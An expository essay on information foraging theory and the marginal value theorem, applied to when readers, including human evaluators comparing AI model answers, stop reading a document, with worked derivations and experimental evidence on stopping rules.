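# Information foraging theory and when readers stop reading a document

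## What information foraging theory says and where it came from

Information foraging theory is an account of how people search for, choose and read information when their time is short. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed it in the 1990s at Xerox PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto, California. They took the mathematics from biologists' studies of how animals feed. They assumed that reading takes time, and that people who can adapt will tend to read in ways that get them more useful information per minute. They used this assumption to predict when a reader gives up on a document and which material a reader never opens.

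Suppose an evaluator judges an AI language model's answers for the company that built it. The evaluator has forty user questions to get through, each with two answers of about 1,200 words, and must choose the better answer to each question. At 240 words a minute, a typical silent reading speed for adults, one answer takes five minutes and a pair takes ten. Reading all forty pairs would take nearly seven hours, without checking any facts or rereading difficult passages. Partway through most of these answers, the evaluator will have to decide whether to keep reading.

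The usual name for this task is preference comparison. Evaluators also score single answers (rating) and look for false statements or faulty reasoning (error checking). In training, developers often fit a second model, called a reward model, to many thousands of comparisons so that it gives higher scores to the answers people preferred. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Other methods adjust the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. In testing, developers and outside groups count how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, and publish a win rate or a ranking. Both uses normally depend only on which answer the evaluator chose, so a choice made after two paragraphs counts the same as one made after a full reading.

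### The feeding analogy and its terms

Pyke's *Optimal Foraging Theory* (2019), an encyclopedia chapter, illustrates the biological problem with a hummingbird. The bird gets nectar quickly when it arrives at a fresh flower, but its intake slows as the remaining nectar becomes harder to obtain. It could feed quickly again at another flower, but flying there takes time and energy. The bird spends too much time flying if it leaves flowers too early, and too much time extracting the last of the nectar if it leaves too late.

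A patch is a bounded source of information that a reader can stay in or leave. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, notes that a patch may be a web page, a whole site or a directory, depending on the level of analysis. For the evaluator, the patch is a model's answer, though it could also be a paragraph. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of how blind people troubleshoot with online forums and generative AI, already counts both forum threads and AI responses as patches.

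The gain curve shows the total useful information a reader gains from a patch as a function of the time spent in it. What counts as useful depends on the reader's task, and Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, insisted that a document's value can be assessed only against that task and is not a property of the document itself. Bryant reports that Pirolli later proposed measuring the value of information as the outcome a person can expect with it, minus the outcome without it, minus the resources spent getting it. By that measure, a correct and helpful paragraph is worth nothing to an evaluator if it could not change the verdict, however much it would help the user who asked.

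In an invented example, the evaluator picks up four useful points in the first minute with an answer, three in the second, two in the third, one in the fourth and none in the fifth. The gain curve therefore rises through 4, 7, 9 and 10 points and then goes flat. The marginal rate is the slope of the curve, or the information gained per unit of time at a given moment. It starts at about four points a minute and falls to zero. Between-patch time is the time spent finding, opening and settling into the next patch. It is short between two answers to the same question and longer between pairs, when the evaluator has to record a verdict and take in a new question. In this example, it averages one minute.

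The average rate is the total information gained divided by the total time spent reading and moving between patches. If every patch is alike, with *g*(*t*) for the gain after *t* minutes and *T* for the between-patch time, the average rate is *g*(*t*) / (*T* + *t*). An evaluator who reads each answer for three minutes gets 9 points in 4 minutes, including one minute between answers, or 2.25 points a minute. One who reads every answer to the end gets 10 points in 6 minutes, or about 1.67 a minute. A reader maximizes the average rate by leaving each patch when the marginal rate has fallen to the highest average rate the reader can achieve. Biologists call this result the marginal value theorem.

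All of this depends on the gain curve bending, which doesn't happen with every text. In the document browser that Pirolli and Card analysed in 1995, relevant and irrelevant titles appeared in random order, so users gained at the same rate throughout the list and the curve was a straight line. Sorting the titles by likely relevance would have made the curve rise steeply and then flatten. Pirolli and Card suspected that returns diminish in most tasks even without sorting, because relevant documents repeat one another. A model's answer that opens with a summary and then elaborates would have a curve like the sorted list's. If an answer's one serious error were in the ninth paragraph, the curve would flatten and then jump at the error, and an evaluator who stopped reading after three minutes might miss it.

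The analogy is also loose in other ways. A hummingbird uses up the nectar it drinks, but reading leaves a text unchanged and reduces only the reader's need for it. Bryant points out that people also organise information deliberately, generally in ways they think will make it easier to use, which flowers don't do for hummingbirds.

### From aviaries to document browsers

Information foraging theory grew out of optimal foraging theory in biology, which dates from two 1966 papers, one by Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka and the other by John Emlen. Early researchers asked what an animal should eat, which patches it should visit, how long it should stay in each and how it should move. In 1973 Eric Charnov worked out the classic answer to how long an animal should stay, and he published it in 1976. Meanwhile, researchers at Oxford gave birds artificial food patches in aviaries. As Charnov's model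 predicted, the birds spent less time in each patch when the habitat was richer and more time when travel between patches took longer. Pyke credits these early successes with much of the enthusiasm that followed.

Pirolli and Card argued that, with electronic collections growing fast, the difficulty was no longer collecting information but making good use of the user's time. Their 1995 conference paper applied the foraging models to Scatter/Gather, a browser that sorted a large collection into about ten clusters, displayed typical words and titles for each, and let the user pick some clusters and sort them again. The test collection held more than a million documents. Pirolli and Card timed each operation as four PARC researchers, including themselves, looked for relevant documents for an hour. They used the timings to model an ideal user, who keeps narrowing the collection early on and switches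 to collecting titles later, or once a cluster is rich enough. The model calculated the best strategy, but a study of four researchers, two of whom had invented the theory, could not show that ordinary users behave that way.

*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999), published four years later in *Psychological Review*, stated the theory more fully. It added an account of how people judge material they have not yet read, along with a computer simulation of a person using such a system.

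Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue in *Information Farming* that people who prompt a generative AI model and then refine its output are growing information in one place instead of gathering it from patch to patch, and that this will increasingly displace foraging. That may well describe the user who wrote the question, but it does not describe the evaluator, who receives two finished texts written to somebody else's prompt and cannot ask for a shorter version of either.

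### Patch, scent and diet

The theory has three parts. Patch models deal with when to leave a source. Scent models deal with how a reader uses visible cues, such as titles and headings, to estimate how useful the unread material will be. This estimate is called information scent. Diet models deal with which kinds of item are worth reading.

The diet model ranks kinds of items by profitability, which is a kind's average gain divided by its average handling time. The reader starts with the most profitable kind and adds the next only if its profitability at least matches the average rate of gain the reader already gets from the better kinds. Otherwise, handling the poorer items would use time the reader could spend finding better ones.

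Bryant repeats an example of Pirolli's about a woman who runs a small business by email. Each order earns her $10. Junk mail earns her an average of ten cents a message, because one in a hundred contains an offer that saves her $10. Either kind takes a minute to read. When orders come once every 240 minutes, reading only orders earns her $10 per 241 minutes, or about four cents a minute. Junk mail earns ten cents a minute, so she should read it too. When orders come once an hour, reading only orders earns about 16 cents a minute, so she should ignore junk mail. Whether she should read junk mail depends on how often the more valuable orders arrive, not on how much junk mail she gets.

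Suppose that following up one cited source takes the evaluator four minutes and seldom changes the verdict. If there is a long queue of pairs that are quick to judge, the model predicts that the evaluator will stop checking citations, whether an answer cites three sources or thirty. The evaluator might check them again if the pairs were closely matched, because reading alone would then yield little per minute.

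### What the theory assumes about people

Any such model needs three sets of assumptions, which Bryant takes from Pirolli's later work. Decision assumptions specify the choice under study, such as when to leave an answer. Currency assumptions specify how to score that choice, for example in useful points per minute. Constraint assumptions specify what limits the reader, which for an evaluator would include reading speed, memory and screen layout. Pirolli also claims that people search for information with mental mechanisms that first evolved for finding food. The model's calculations don't depend on this claim, because an evaluator who learned to skim at work faces the same trade-off between staying and leaving.

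Pirolli and Card wrote in 1995 that using optimality models does not mean assuming that people have perfect information and unlimited powers of calculation. They thought it more realistic that people settle for choices that are good enough, given what they know. Researchers use the optimum as a benchmark. They calculate how long a reader would stay to gain the most per minute, then compare that with how long real readers stay. They should expect some difference, because the simplest models assume the forager knows things that an evaluator an hour into the job has had no chance to learn, such as how good the remaining answers will be.

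### Whether optimality can be tested

Biologists have disagreed about whether a benchmark like this can ever be proved wrong. Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, argued that it cannot. To test whether an animal feeds optimally, a researcher must first decide what the animal's behaviour is for. If the animal misses the predicted optimum, the researcher can conclude that the behaviour serves some other purpose, and with enough ingenuity will always find one that fits. The biologist John Maynard Smith had already conceded that researchers must assume optimality and can test only what a behaviour is for. Pierce and Ollason thought this did not solve the problem, because researchers also have to guess which features of the environment matter to the animal, and can change that guess too. They compared these adjustments to the epicycles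 astronomers once used to defend the theory that the planets circle the earth.

Both sides cite Richard Cowie's 1977 experiment, in which great tits stayed in each patch longer than predicted. The discrepancy disappeared when Cowie allowed for the different amounts of energy the birds used in travelling and searching. Pyke counts this as quantitative support for the theory. Pierce and Ollason object that Cowie should have measured those amounts experimentally before relying on them. They are right on this point, because an unverified correction made after a prediction has failed is weak evidence. But only the exact durations needed correcting. The finding that birds stay longer when travel takes longer did not depend on the correction, and according to Pyke many later studies agree with it. The model's exact predictions have been less successful, as animals typically stay longer than predicted.

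Defenders of the theory reply that researchers test particular models, and that these do fail. If animals overstay, it may be because travelling exposes them to predators. Researchers can add that danger to the model, and new observations can then contradict the revised version. Pyke regards this as standard scientific practice. Nonacs and Dill, in *Is satisficing an alternative to optimal foraging theory?*, likewise argue that the approach generates competing, testable hypotheses within its own framework. They consider satisficing, which means settling for any option that meets a minimum standard, either a trivial idea or a special case of optimal foraging.

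Part of the difficulty goes away with human readers because, unlike great tits, they can be told what to maximize. Pirolli and Card could tell their participants that the value of a session was the number of relevant documents collected, which settled the currency in advance. The currency is harder to identify for a paid evaluator at work, who may want to reach accurate verdicts, earn more per hour or avoid trouble with the company's quality checks. Leaving an answer after two minutes could be the best policy for one of these aims and a poor one for another. A fair test therefore has to state the currency and estimate the gain curve before anyone looks at the reading times.

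## The marginal value theorem applied to leaving a document

Charnov devised the marginal value theorem for animals feeding in patches. The same mathematics applies to reading, but several of the theorem's premises fit documents less well than they fit food patches.

### Deriving the best leaving time

Suppose that all documents have the same gain curve *g*(*t*) and that the reader needs *b* minutes to get from one to the next. (This is the between-patch time, *T* in the earlier formula.) A reader who gives each document *t* minutes gains at an average rate of

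*R*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*b* + *t*)

The reader controls only *t*. To find its best value, differentiate *R* with the quotient rule:

*R*′(*t*) = [*g*′(*t*) (*b* + *t*) − *g*(*t*)] / (*b* + *t*)²

Here *g*′(*t*) is the slope of the gain curve, or the marginal rate. Because *g*(*t*) / (*b* + *t*) is just *R*(*t*), the expression simplifies to

*R*′(*t*) = [*g*′(*t*) − *R*(*t*)] / (*b* + *t*)

The denominator is always positive. The average rate therefore rises for as long as the marginal rate is above it and falls once the marginal rate drops below it, much as a student's average mark rises only when the next mark beats it. If the marginal rate keeps falling as the reader goes on, the two rates meet once, and the reader does best to leave at that moment:

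*g*′(*t*) = *R*(*t*)

The evaluator in the earlier example gained four, three, two and one points in successive minutes, with a minute between answers. Leaving after one minute earns 4 points in 2 minutes, or 2 a minute. Leaving after two earns 7 points in 3 minutes, or about 2.33 a minute. A third minute would add 2 points but lower the average to 2.25, so the evaluator should leave after two.

The best leaving time can also be found on a graph with time on the horizontal axis and points gained on the vertical axis. The gain curve starts at zero and flattens as it climbs. A straight line to any place on the curve from the point on the time axis *b* minutes to the left of zero rises *g*(*t*) points over *b* + *t* minutes, so its slope is the average rate of a reader who leaves at time *t*. The steepest such line touches the curve without crossing it, at the best leaving time, where the line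 and the curve have the same slope. *A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) has an equivalent drawing, in which the curve stays at zero for the between-patch time and then begins to rise.

Real documents differ from one another, and Pirolli and Card used a version of the theorem that allows for this. If the reader comes across λᵢ documents of kind *i* for every minute spent between documents, the average rate is

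*R* = Σ λᵢ *g*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) / (1 + Σ λᵢ *t*ᵢ)

The best policy is to leave every document at the same marginal rate, the overall average *R*, because the reader could spend the next minute gaining information at that rate elsewhere. *MVT Explorer*, an interactive teaching page (Pavlic, 2026), describes the average rate as the opportunity cost of time.

### A worked example

Take a document with the gain curve *g*(*t*) = 10(1 − *e*^(−*t*/2)), where *t* is in minutes. It holds 10 useful points in all. The reader gains at 5 points a minute to begin with, and the rate falls by about 39% with each minute that passes. The marginal rate is 5*e*^(−*t*/2), so the reader should leave when

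5*e*^(−*t*/2) = 10(1 − *e*^(−*t*/2)) / (*b* + *t*)

Multiplying both sides by (*b* + *t*)*e*^(*t*/2) and dividing by 5 gives *b* + *t* = 2(*e*^(*t*/2) − 1). With *x* written for *t*/2, this becomes

*e*^*x* = 1 + *x* + *b*/2

Trying a few values of *x* is enough to solve it. If the next document is 30 seconds away (*b* = 0.5), *x* is about 0.63, and the reader leaves after about 1.27 minutes with 47% of the content. If it is 2 minutes away, *x* is about 1.15, and the reader leaves after about 2.29 minutes with 68%. The rates for the second case are as follows.

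| Minutes in the document | Points gained | Marginal rate | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.03 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 6.32 | 1.84 | 1.58 |
| 2.29 | 6.82 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 7.77 | 1.12 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 9.18 | 0.41 | 1.31 |

The average rate hardly changes near its peak. A reader who stays 3 minutes, almost a third longer than the optimum, lowers the average rate by only about 2%, while leaving after one minute or after five lowers it by roughly a sixth. Readers therefore have little reason to leave at exactly the optimal time, and a finding that they stay somewhat too long is not evidence of much inefficiency.

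If documents vary and the reader averages 2 points a minute overall, the reader leaves the document above when its rate, 5*e*^(−*t*/2), has fallen to 2. This happens after 1.83 minutes, when the reader has gained 60% of the content. A document half as rich, with 5 points in all, starts at only 2.5 points a minute, so the reader leaves it after 0.45 minutes with 20% of the content. The overall average is 2 points a minute if the two kinds of document are equally common and moving between documents takes about 37 seconds, because the reader then gains an average of 3.5 points every 1.75 minutes.

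On the same curve, a document with 4 points or fewer never yields more than 2 points a minute, so the reader should skip it. *The Rising Entropy of English in the Attention Economy* (Pilgrim, Guo and Hills, 2021) derives the corresponding rule for items that people consume whole, such as short posts. An item is worth the time only if its value divided by its handling time is at least the overall rate the media platform offers.

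### What the theorem predicts

Readers should stay longer in a document when the next one takes longer to reach. In the picture, a longer between-patch time moves the marked point to the left, and the line from it touches the curve further along. Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008), in *Patch leaving in humans*, provide figures for checking the arithmetic. In their computer game, fish appeared in a pond at a rate proportional to the number left, so a pond's expected gain curve has the same shape as the document's. In their simulations, the best fixed stay was 93 seconds when moving to a new pond took 25 seconds, and 74 seconds when it took 15. The equation above, with the pond's rate of 0.005 per second in place of one half per minute, gives 92 and 73 seconds.

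People adjust how long they stay in the direction the theorem predicts, but they often don't leave at the predicted time. Wolfe reports in a conference abstract, *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time to move ...*, that people in basic laboratory foraging tasks tend to stay longer when travel takes longer. But the 100 people who played the fishing game for money stayed much too long, even though the instructions had warned them against it. The theorem also predicts that a faster interface will have a drawback, because evaluators will read less of each answer when the next pair appears sooner.

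Readers should leave a document earlier when their surroundings are richer. With an average rate of 1 point a minute, the reader in the worked example stays with the 10-point document until they have gained 80% of its content. At 2 points a minute the share is 60%, and at 3 it is 40%. The document is the same each time, so a researcher cannot predict how long people will read it without knowing what else they could be reading.

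How richer documents affect leaving time depends on the way in which they are richer. If every document doubles in value, *g*(*t*) doubles on both sides of the condition and the factor cancels. The reader's average rate doubles, but the best leaving time stays at 2.29 minutes. If instead every document delivers the same 10 points twice as fast, the reader leaves after 1.51 minutes, with 78% of the content rather than 68%. Bryant treats these two improvements as having the same effect on the length of stay, but the algebra does not support that. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, noted that biologists had relied heavily on graphical arguments for such predictions, and worked out the sensitivities mathematically.

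Pilgrim and colleagues proposed that a similar pressure has changed written English. They measured word entropy, which is high when a text uses varied words and low when it repeats itself, in 2,000-word samples of American fiction, non-fiction, news and magazines. Word entropy has risen in all four since about 1900. They suggest that easier access to media made readers choosier, and writers responded by putting more information into less space. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because they built the model to explain a trend they had already found, and a more varied vocabulary need not carry more useful information.

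Readers should leave poorer documents sooner, as the worked example showed. An evaluator following the theorem would read 60% of a rich answer's content and 20% of a poor one's, so the verdict on the poor answer would rest on much less reading. This is efficient if the evaluator is right about which answer is poor, as the model assumes.

### The premises and their weak points

*Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* criticises the basic patch model for leaving out realistic assumptions about the environment and the forager's behaviour. Five of the model's premises deserve attention when it is applied to reading.

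The theorem assumes that returns diminish, but many texts start slowly, with definitions and background, and become useful later. The theorem can handle this because a slow start acts like extra between-patch time, and the steepest line still touches the curve somewhere beyond it. The reader then has to look ahead, though, instead of watching only the current rate. The general rule is to leave at time *t* only if [*g*(*t* + *u*) − *g*(*t*)] / *u* is below *R* for every further stay *u*, meaning that no amount of further reading would yield the average rate. For a curve that only flattens, this reduces to the ordinary condition.

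Some evidence suggests that returns diminish in document collections. In *Scatter/Gather Browsing Communicates the Topic Structure of a Very Large Text Collection*, Pirolli, Schank and colleagues (1996) retrieved the 200 most similar documents for each of 29 test queries and had the software sort each set into five clusters. When they ranked the clusters by the number of relevant documents, an exponential decline fitted better than a straight line or a power law. A user who opened the richest cluster first would see a curve much like the one in the worked example. However, paragraphs within a document could follow a different pattern from clusters of documents.

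The theorem also assumes that gain is smooth, whereas readers find useful facts one at a time. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that the theorem is only an approximation when a patch contains few separate items, because chance makes the current rate hard to estimate. A find can then be a reason to stay or to leave. If some ponds hold far more fish than others, a catch suggests a good pond, and an angler should stay longer. If all ponds hold nearly the same number, a catch means that one fewer is left, and the angler should leave sooner. These effects cancel only when the fish are scattered at random, and a fixed stay is then best whatever the catch. In the simulations, an angler who gave every pond the same well-chosen time did as well as possible with randomly scattered fish, achieved 95% of the maximum when ponds were nearly equal, and achieved about 90% when they were very unequal.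 The approximation is tolerable in these cases, but it would be less accurate for a document with one or two important facts.

The reader also has to know the gain curve and the average rate. In *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) asked how an animal could know either, particularly when it finds food by chance. One answer is that it learns from the patches it has already visited. In their simulations, this worked best when finds were steady and patches were alike and did not change over time. When finds were large and unpredictable, foragers that judged a patch by what they found there could do worse than foragers that always stayed for the same time. An evaluator has had a fair chance to learn what a typical answer yields by the fortieth pair of a job, but not by the second.

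A reader doesn't need to do calculus to leave at about the time the theorem predicts. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2018) describes a forager that keeps a running tally, which drifts as time passes and shifts with each find, and leaves when the tally reaches a threshold. With the right settings and no noise, this forager leaves at exactly the predicted time, and in simulations it came close under a wide range of conditions. It still needs an estimate of the average rate to choose those settings. *Discretionary task interleaving* (Payne, Duggan and Neth, 2007) gives reason to doubt that people use such an estimate. Participants divided their time between two word puzzles, and the ease of the other puzzle seemed to have little effect on when they switched. They still spent more time on the more productive puzzle, so people may do reasonably well with simpler stopping rules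 that don't require an average.

The theorem assumes that there is always another document to move to and that reading one does not use up the others. *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020) shows that this matters in small environments, where a forager soon returns to patches it has already depleted and each return is worth less. An evaluator with only two answers and four minutes has a different problem. The best division of time still equalizes the two marginal rates, but the time limit now sets their level. For the 10-point and 5-point documents above, the evaluator should spend 2.69 minutes on the richer and 1.31 on the poorer, leaving both at a marginal rate of 1.3. The poorer one gets almost three times as long as it did when the average rate was 2.

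Finally, the theorem assumes that the reader is trying to maximize the rate of gain. Pirolli and Card assumed that foragers maximize their long-run average, but acknowledged other possible aims, such as those of people who hunt in groups when game is unpredictable, accepting a lower average catch to reduce the risk of several days without food. An evaluator checking medical advice might read slowly to the end for a similar reason, since one missed error could matter more than a dozen missed points. The model can account for this by giving later paragraphs a higher value, which raises the marginal rate and predicts that the evaluator will read for longer. But an analyst who raises the value only after seeing evaluators read to the end is making the kind of adjustment that Pierce and Ollason objected to.

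### Three hard cases

If a proof's value lies entirely in its last line, a reader might gain nothing for four minutes and then 10 points at once. The marginal rate is zero from the first line, so a reader who compared only the current rate with the average would leave immediately. The look-ahead rule gives a better answer, which is to finish the proof, because 10 points in four minutes is 2.5 a minute and the average is 2. If the proof took six minutes, the rate would be only 1.67 a minute, and the reader should not start.

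The case for continuing also gets stronger as the reader goes on, whereas in an ordinary document it gets weaker. Someone who mistakenly started the six-minute proof and has spent two minutes on it has four minutes left, which will yield an average of 2.5 points each. This assumes the reader believes that the last line will deliver all 10 points. A reader who gives it an even chance expects only 5, which isn't enough to justify starting even the four-minute proof.

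A report with its conclusion at the end is similar, except that the reader can skip to the conclusion. Suppose the body has the curve 6(1 − *e*^(−*t*/2)) and takes eight minutes, and the conclusion then gives 5 points in one minute. If the average is 2 points a minute, the theorem says that someone reading in order should leave after 49 seconds with 2 points, before reaching the conclusion, which is the most valuable page. Reading on to the end would add 8.9 points but take another 8.2 minutes, or about 1.1 points a minute.

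A reader who can turn straight to the end avoids this problem. The conclusion becomes a separate patch worth 5 points a minute, and the reader should go there first. The theorem leads to different results in the two cases because the analyst has divided the document into patches differently, and the theorem can't be used to determine which division is right. Skipping ahead would not help with the proof, because its last line is useful only to a reader who has followed the earlier steps.

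The remaining case is a reader who has only one document, and so has no between-patch time and no average rate from other documents. One way to extend the theorem to this case is to let *b*, the time between documents, grow. When *b* is an hour, the reader of the 10-point document stays about 7.1 minutes and gets 97% of it. As *b* grows without limit, the reading time also grows without limit, so a reader with only one document should continue until the gain stops or the time runs out.

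Even someone with only one document can almost always do something else, such as go for a walk or go home. Pavlic's opportunity cost is then the value of doing that instead. The condition keeps the same form, but *R* must now express the value of a walk in useful points per minute, and the theorem provides no way to find that number.

### The Scatter/Gather browser

Pirolli and Card applied the patch model to Scatter/Gather by treating each cluster of documents as a patch. After choosing a cluster, the user opened a scrolling list of its titles, judged each one, and copied the relevant ones into a separate window.

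Their analysis uses the proportion of relevant titles in the cluster (*P*), the time needed to judge a title, and the time needed to copy a relevant one. Every title takes time to judge, but only relevant ones take time to copy, so each title takes an average of judging time + *P* × copying time. The user therefore collects relevant documents at a constant rate of *P* / (judging time + *P* × copying time). With invented figures of one relevant title in five, two seconds to judge and five to copy, the user collects one document every 15 seconds, or four a minute.

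When a user collects documents from a cluster at a constant rate, the marginal value theorem gives no reason to stop partway through. If four documents a minute is above the user's overall average, the user should work through the whole list, and if it is below, the user should skip the cluster. Sorting the titles by likely relevance would make the rate fall as the user moves down the list. Pirolli and Card predicted that users would then collect documents at a higher overall rate and leave each cluster earlier. A better sorting method would strengthen both effects.

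This prediction concerned a feature Scatter/Gather did not yet have, so Pirolli and Card had no leaving times to compare with it. A test would have needed two versions of the browser, one with sorted lists and one with unsorted lists, and a record of how far down each list people went.

Pirolli and colleagues ran a larger experiment with the browser the following year. Sixteen adults, most of them Stanford graduate students, looked for documents on easy, medium and hard topics, which differed in how many relevant documents the collection held. Half used Scatter/Gather and half used an ordinary word search. *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection* (Pirolli, 1997) reported a numerical fit to data from these sessions, but the fit was for the diet model. People chose more clusters when topics were easier, and the model predicted the number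 to within about 25%.

Pirolli also found that users passed over better clusters when the clusters on the screen were better on average. The diet model predicts this, since people should be choosier when better options are available. But the best rejected cluster would tend to be better on such a screen even if people picked at random, so this result adds little support for the model.

The experiment's closest measure of leaving time is how long people worked on each topic. If topics are patches and the average rate is the same throughout, people should stay longest on easy topics and leave hard ones soonest. They did stay longest on easy topics, averaging 23.4 minutes, but they left medium topics sooner than hard ones, after an average of 17.5 minutes compared with 20.2. Pirolli and colleagues suggested that people were watching for a noticeable drop in the rate of finds, which may have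 come earliest with the medium topics. However, someone who leaves when the rate drops is not following the theorem, because a hard topic can yield very little from the start without ever showing a drop.

The order of the topics is another possible explanation. The hard topic always came last in a session, and four of the Scatter/Gather users had a fixed hour for each set of three topics. Those four had no further topic to move on to after the hard one, so leaving it early would not have gained them any more documents.

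## Stopping rules that do not require knowing the optimum

The marginal value theorem requires a reader to compare the marginal rate with an average, but someone who comes across useful points one at a time can't observe the marginal rate. Suppose an evaluator finds points 10, 20 and 30 seconds into an answer and then nothing for 20 seconds. The last 20 seconds suggest a rate of zero, while the whole 50 seconds suggest 3.6 points a minute. Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues (2009), in *Fishing for the Right Words*, explain that when finds are separate and random, the current rate is the chance of a find in the next moment, which a forager can estimate only indirectly from recent finds. The theorem therefore describes a good outcome but not how to reach it. If the evaluator also doesn't know how rich the answer is, the 20 empty seconds could mean that no useful points remain or that the next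 one is a sentence away.

Biologists have therefore studied simpler stopping rules, which use only what a forager can notice while foraging.

### Four rules and one sequence of finds

Under a fixed-time rule, the reader leaves after a set time, whatever they have found. Under a fixed-number rule, the reader leaves after a set number of finds, however long that takes. Under a giving-up-time rule, the reader leaves once a set time has passed since the last find, or since arriving if they have found nothing.

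Green's rule takes its name from R. F. Green, who described it in 1984. The reader starts with a stock of time, *T*, and each find adds a fixed amount, *G*. The reader leaves when the stock runs out, so a visit with *n* finds lasts

*V* = *T* + *nG*

The stock works as a rough estimate of what the patch still holds, because each find raises it and time without a find lowers it. Green compared the process to a clockwork toy that runs down over time but is wound a little more with each find.

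Suppose one answer yields useful points at 10, 20, 30, 75, 90, 110 and 200 seconds, and a second, poorer answer yields only one, at 30 seconds. The settings below are arbitrary but plausible.

| Rule | Leaves the richer answer | Leaves the poorer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time of 120 seconds | at 120 seconds, with 6 points | at 120 seconds, with 1 point |
| Fixed number of 5 points | at 90 seconds, with 5 points | never, so reads to the end |
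| Giving-up time of 40 seconds | at 70 seconds, with 3 points | at 70 seconds, with 1 point |
| Green's rule, *T* = 60 and *G* = 15 seconds | at 150 seconds, with 6 points | at 75 seconds, with 1 point |

A reader using the giving-up-time rule leaves the richer answer five seconds before its fourth point, because one long gap is enough to trigger the rule. A reader using Green's rule has 75 seconds of stock at the third point and 30 left when the fourth arrives. The fixed-number rule works tolerably on the richer answer and very badly on the poorer one. Different settings would change all these times, so the table can't show which rule is best. The best rule depends on how useful points are spread across answers.

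### Clumped, random and even patches

As in the fishing game, a find can be a reason to stay or to leave, depending on how much patches differ. The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the forager finds each remaining item at the same constant rate *a*. The chance that a given item has not been found after *t* seconds is then *q* = *e*^(−*at*). Let *m* be the average number of items in a patch and *n* the number found so far.

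If every patch holds exactly *m* items, *m* − *n* remain, so each find lowers the estimate by one. If items fall at random across patches (a Poisson distribution), the expected number remaining is *mq*, and *n* drops out altogether. If items are clumped, so that a few patches hold many and others hold few, a common model (the negative binomial distribution) gives

(*k* + *n*)*q* / (*k*/*m* + 1 − *q*)

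where a smaller *k* means stronger clumping. Each find now raises the estimate.

We can take realistic values from the fishing game that Hutchinson and colleagues designed. Its ponds held 9.7 fish on average, and each fish surfaced at a rate of 0.005 per second. The expected number of fish left after a minute of fishing, ignoring the time it takes to land a catch, is as follows.

| Ponds | No catches | 3 catches | 5 catches |
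|---|---|---|---|
| Even (10 fish in every pond) | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Random | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Clumped, as in the game | 3.8 | 7.8 | 10.5 |

An angler who has caught nothing should therefore be optimistic about the pond if fish are spread evenly across ponds, and pessimistic if they are clumped. A fixed-number rule is best when patches are perfectly even, and a fixed-time rule is best when they are random. A rule like Green's, in which finds prolong the stay, suits clumped patches. So does a giving-up-time rule, since each find restarts the wait. In simulations by Hutchinson and colleagues, the best giving-up time achieved 97% of the maximum in clumped ponds, 96% in random ones and 88% in nearly even ones.

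All these figures assume that the forager knows which kind of environment it is in. An angler who fished clumped ponds with the ideal policy for even ones would catch only 41% of the maximum. One who fished even ponds with the ideal policy for clumped ones would still catch 85%. A forager that doesn't know how much patches vary therefore does better to assume that they vary a lot.

### Which rules people use

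Hutchinson and colleagues tested whether people change their rule to suit the environment. Each of their 100 players fished for 45 minutes and earned €0.20 per fish. A quarter had nearly even ponds, a quarter had random ones and half had clumped ones. The screen showed the number of fish caught at the current pond, but players had no clock.

The players did not adapt to the type of pond. They stayed about 19 seconds longer for each catch, and this increase did not differ significantly between environments. It was about right for clumped ponds, but it should have been close to zero in random ponds, and in even ponds each catch should have made players leave sooner. No player used the rule of leaving after a fixed number of catches, although it was almost ideal for even ponds and the screen showed the count.

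The time since the last catch, the wait before that catch and the total time at the pond predicted when players left. The number of catches did not, once the analysis allowed for timing. People often misreport how they decide, but the players' own accounts fit this result. Of the 80 who described a strategy, 59 mentioned the time without a catch and only 20 mentioned the number of fish.

Wilke and colleagues repeated the comparison with a mental task instead of fishing. People looked for words they could make from a random string of letters, and could move to a new string when words became scarce. As before, the time since the last word and the time it had taken to find that word strongly influenced when people left, and people failed to adjust to whether strings differed little or widely in quality. They also considered a visible clue to quality that the ponds had lacked, since strings with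 common letters tend to yield more words than strings with rare ones.

Payne and colleagues let people move back and forth between two patches. In one condition, 24 students had ten minutes to divide as they liked between making words from an easy set of letters and a hard one. Other students, who worked on only one set for ten minutes, had averaged about 30 words from the easy set and 15 from the hard set. Those results implied that students should spend about three quarters of their time on the easy set. The 24 students spent 59% of their time on it and switched sets nearly seven times on average.

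Students also waited longer after their last word before leaving the hard set than the easy one. This does not fit a giving-up-time rule, under which the two waits should be equal. They had often sat through a longer gap earlier in the same visit, when a fixed giving-up time would already have made them leave. The two simplest rules also fail, because a fixed-time rule predicts equal time on both sets and a fixed-number rule predicts more time on the hard one.

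Green's rule predicts both the longer visits to the easy set and the longer giving-up times in the hard one. With Payne and colleagues' final settings, *T* = 30 seconds and *G* = 18 seconds, a visit that yields one word lasts 48 seconds and a visit that yields five lasts 120. Words in the longer visit come every 24 seconds on average, so less time is likely to have passed since the last word when the visit ends.

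However, the rule could not reproduce the size of both effects at once. It also could not explain why students left within six seconds of completing a word in 26% of departures from the easy set and 16% from the hard one, since each word should have given them another *G* seconds. Payne and colleagues reasoned that people like to switch tasks at natural breaks, so they added a 10% chance of leaving whenever a student completed a word. The model then fitted most of the measurements.

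The anglers did something similar. About a fifth of their departures came within four seconds of a catch, usually after a long wait for it. Hutchinson and colleagues suspected that players had decided during the wait to leave after the next fish, so that the time they had already spent would not be wasted. That would be a mistake, since the time is gone whether or not they catch a fish. Both explanations fit the results, and neither experiment can distinguish between them.

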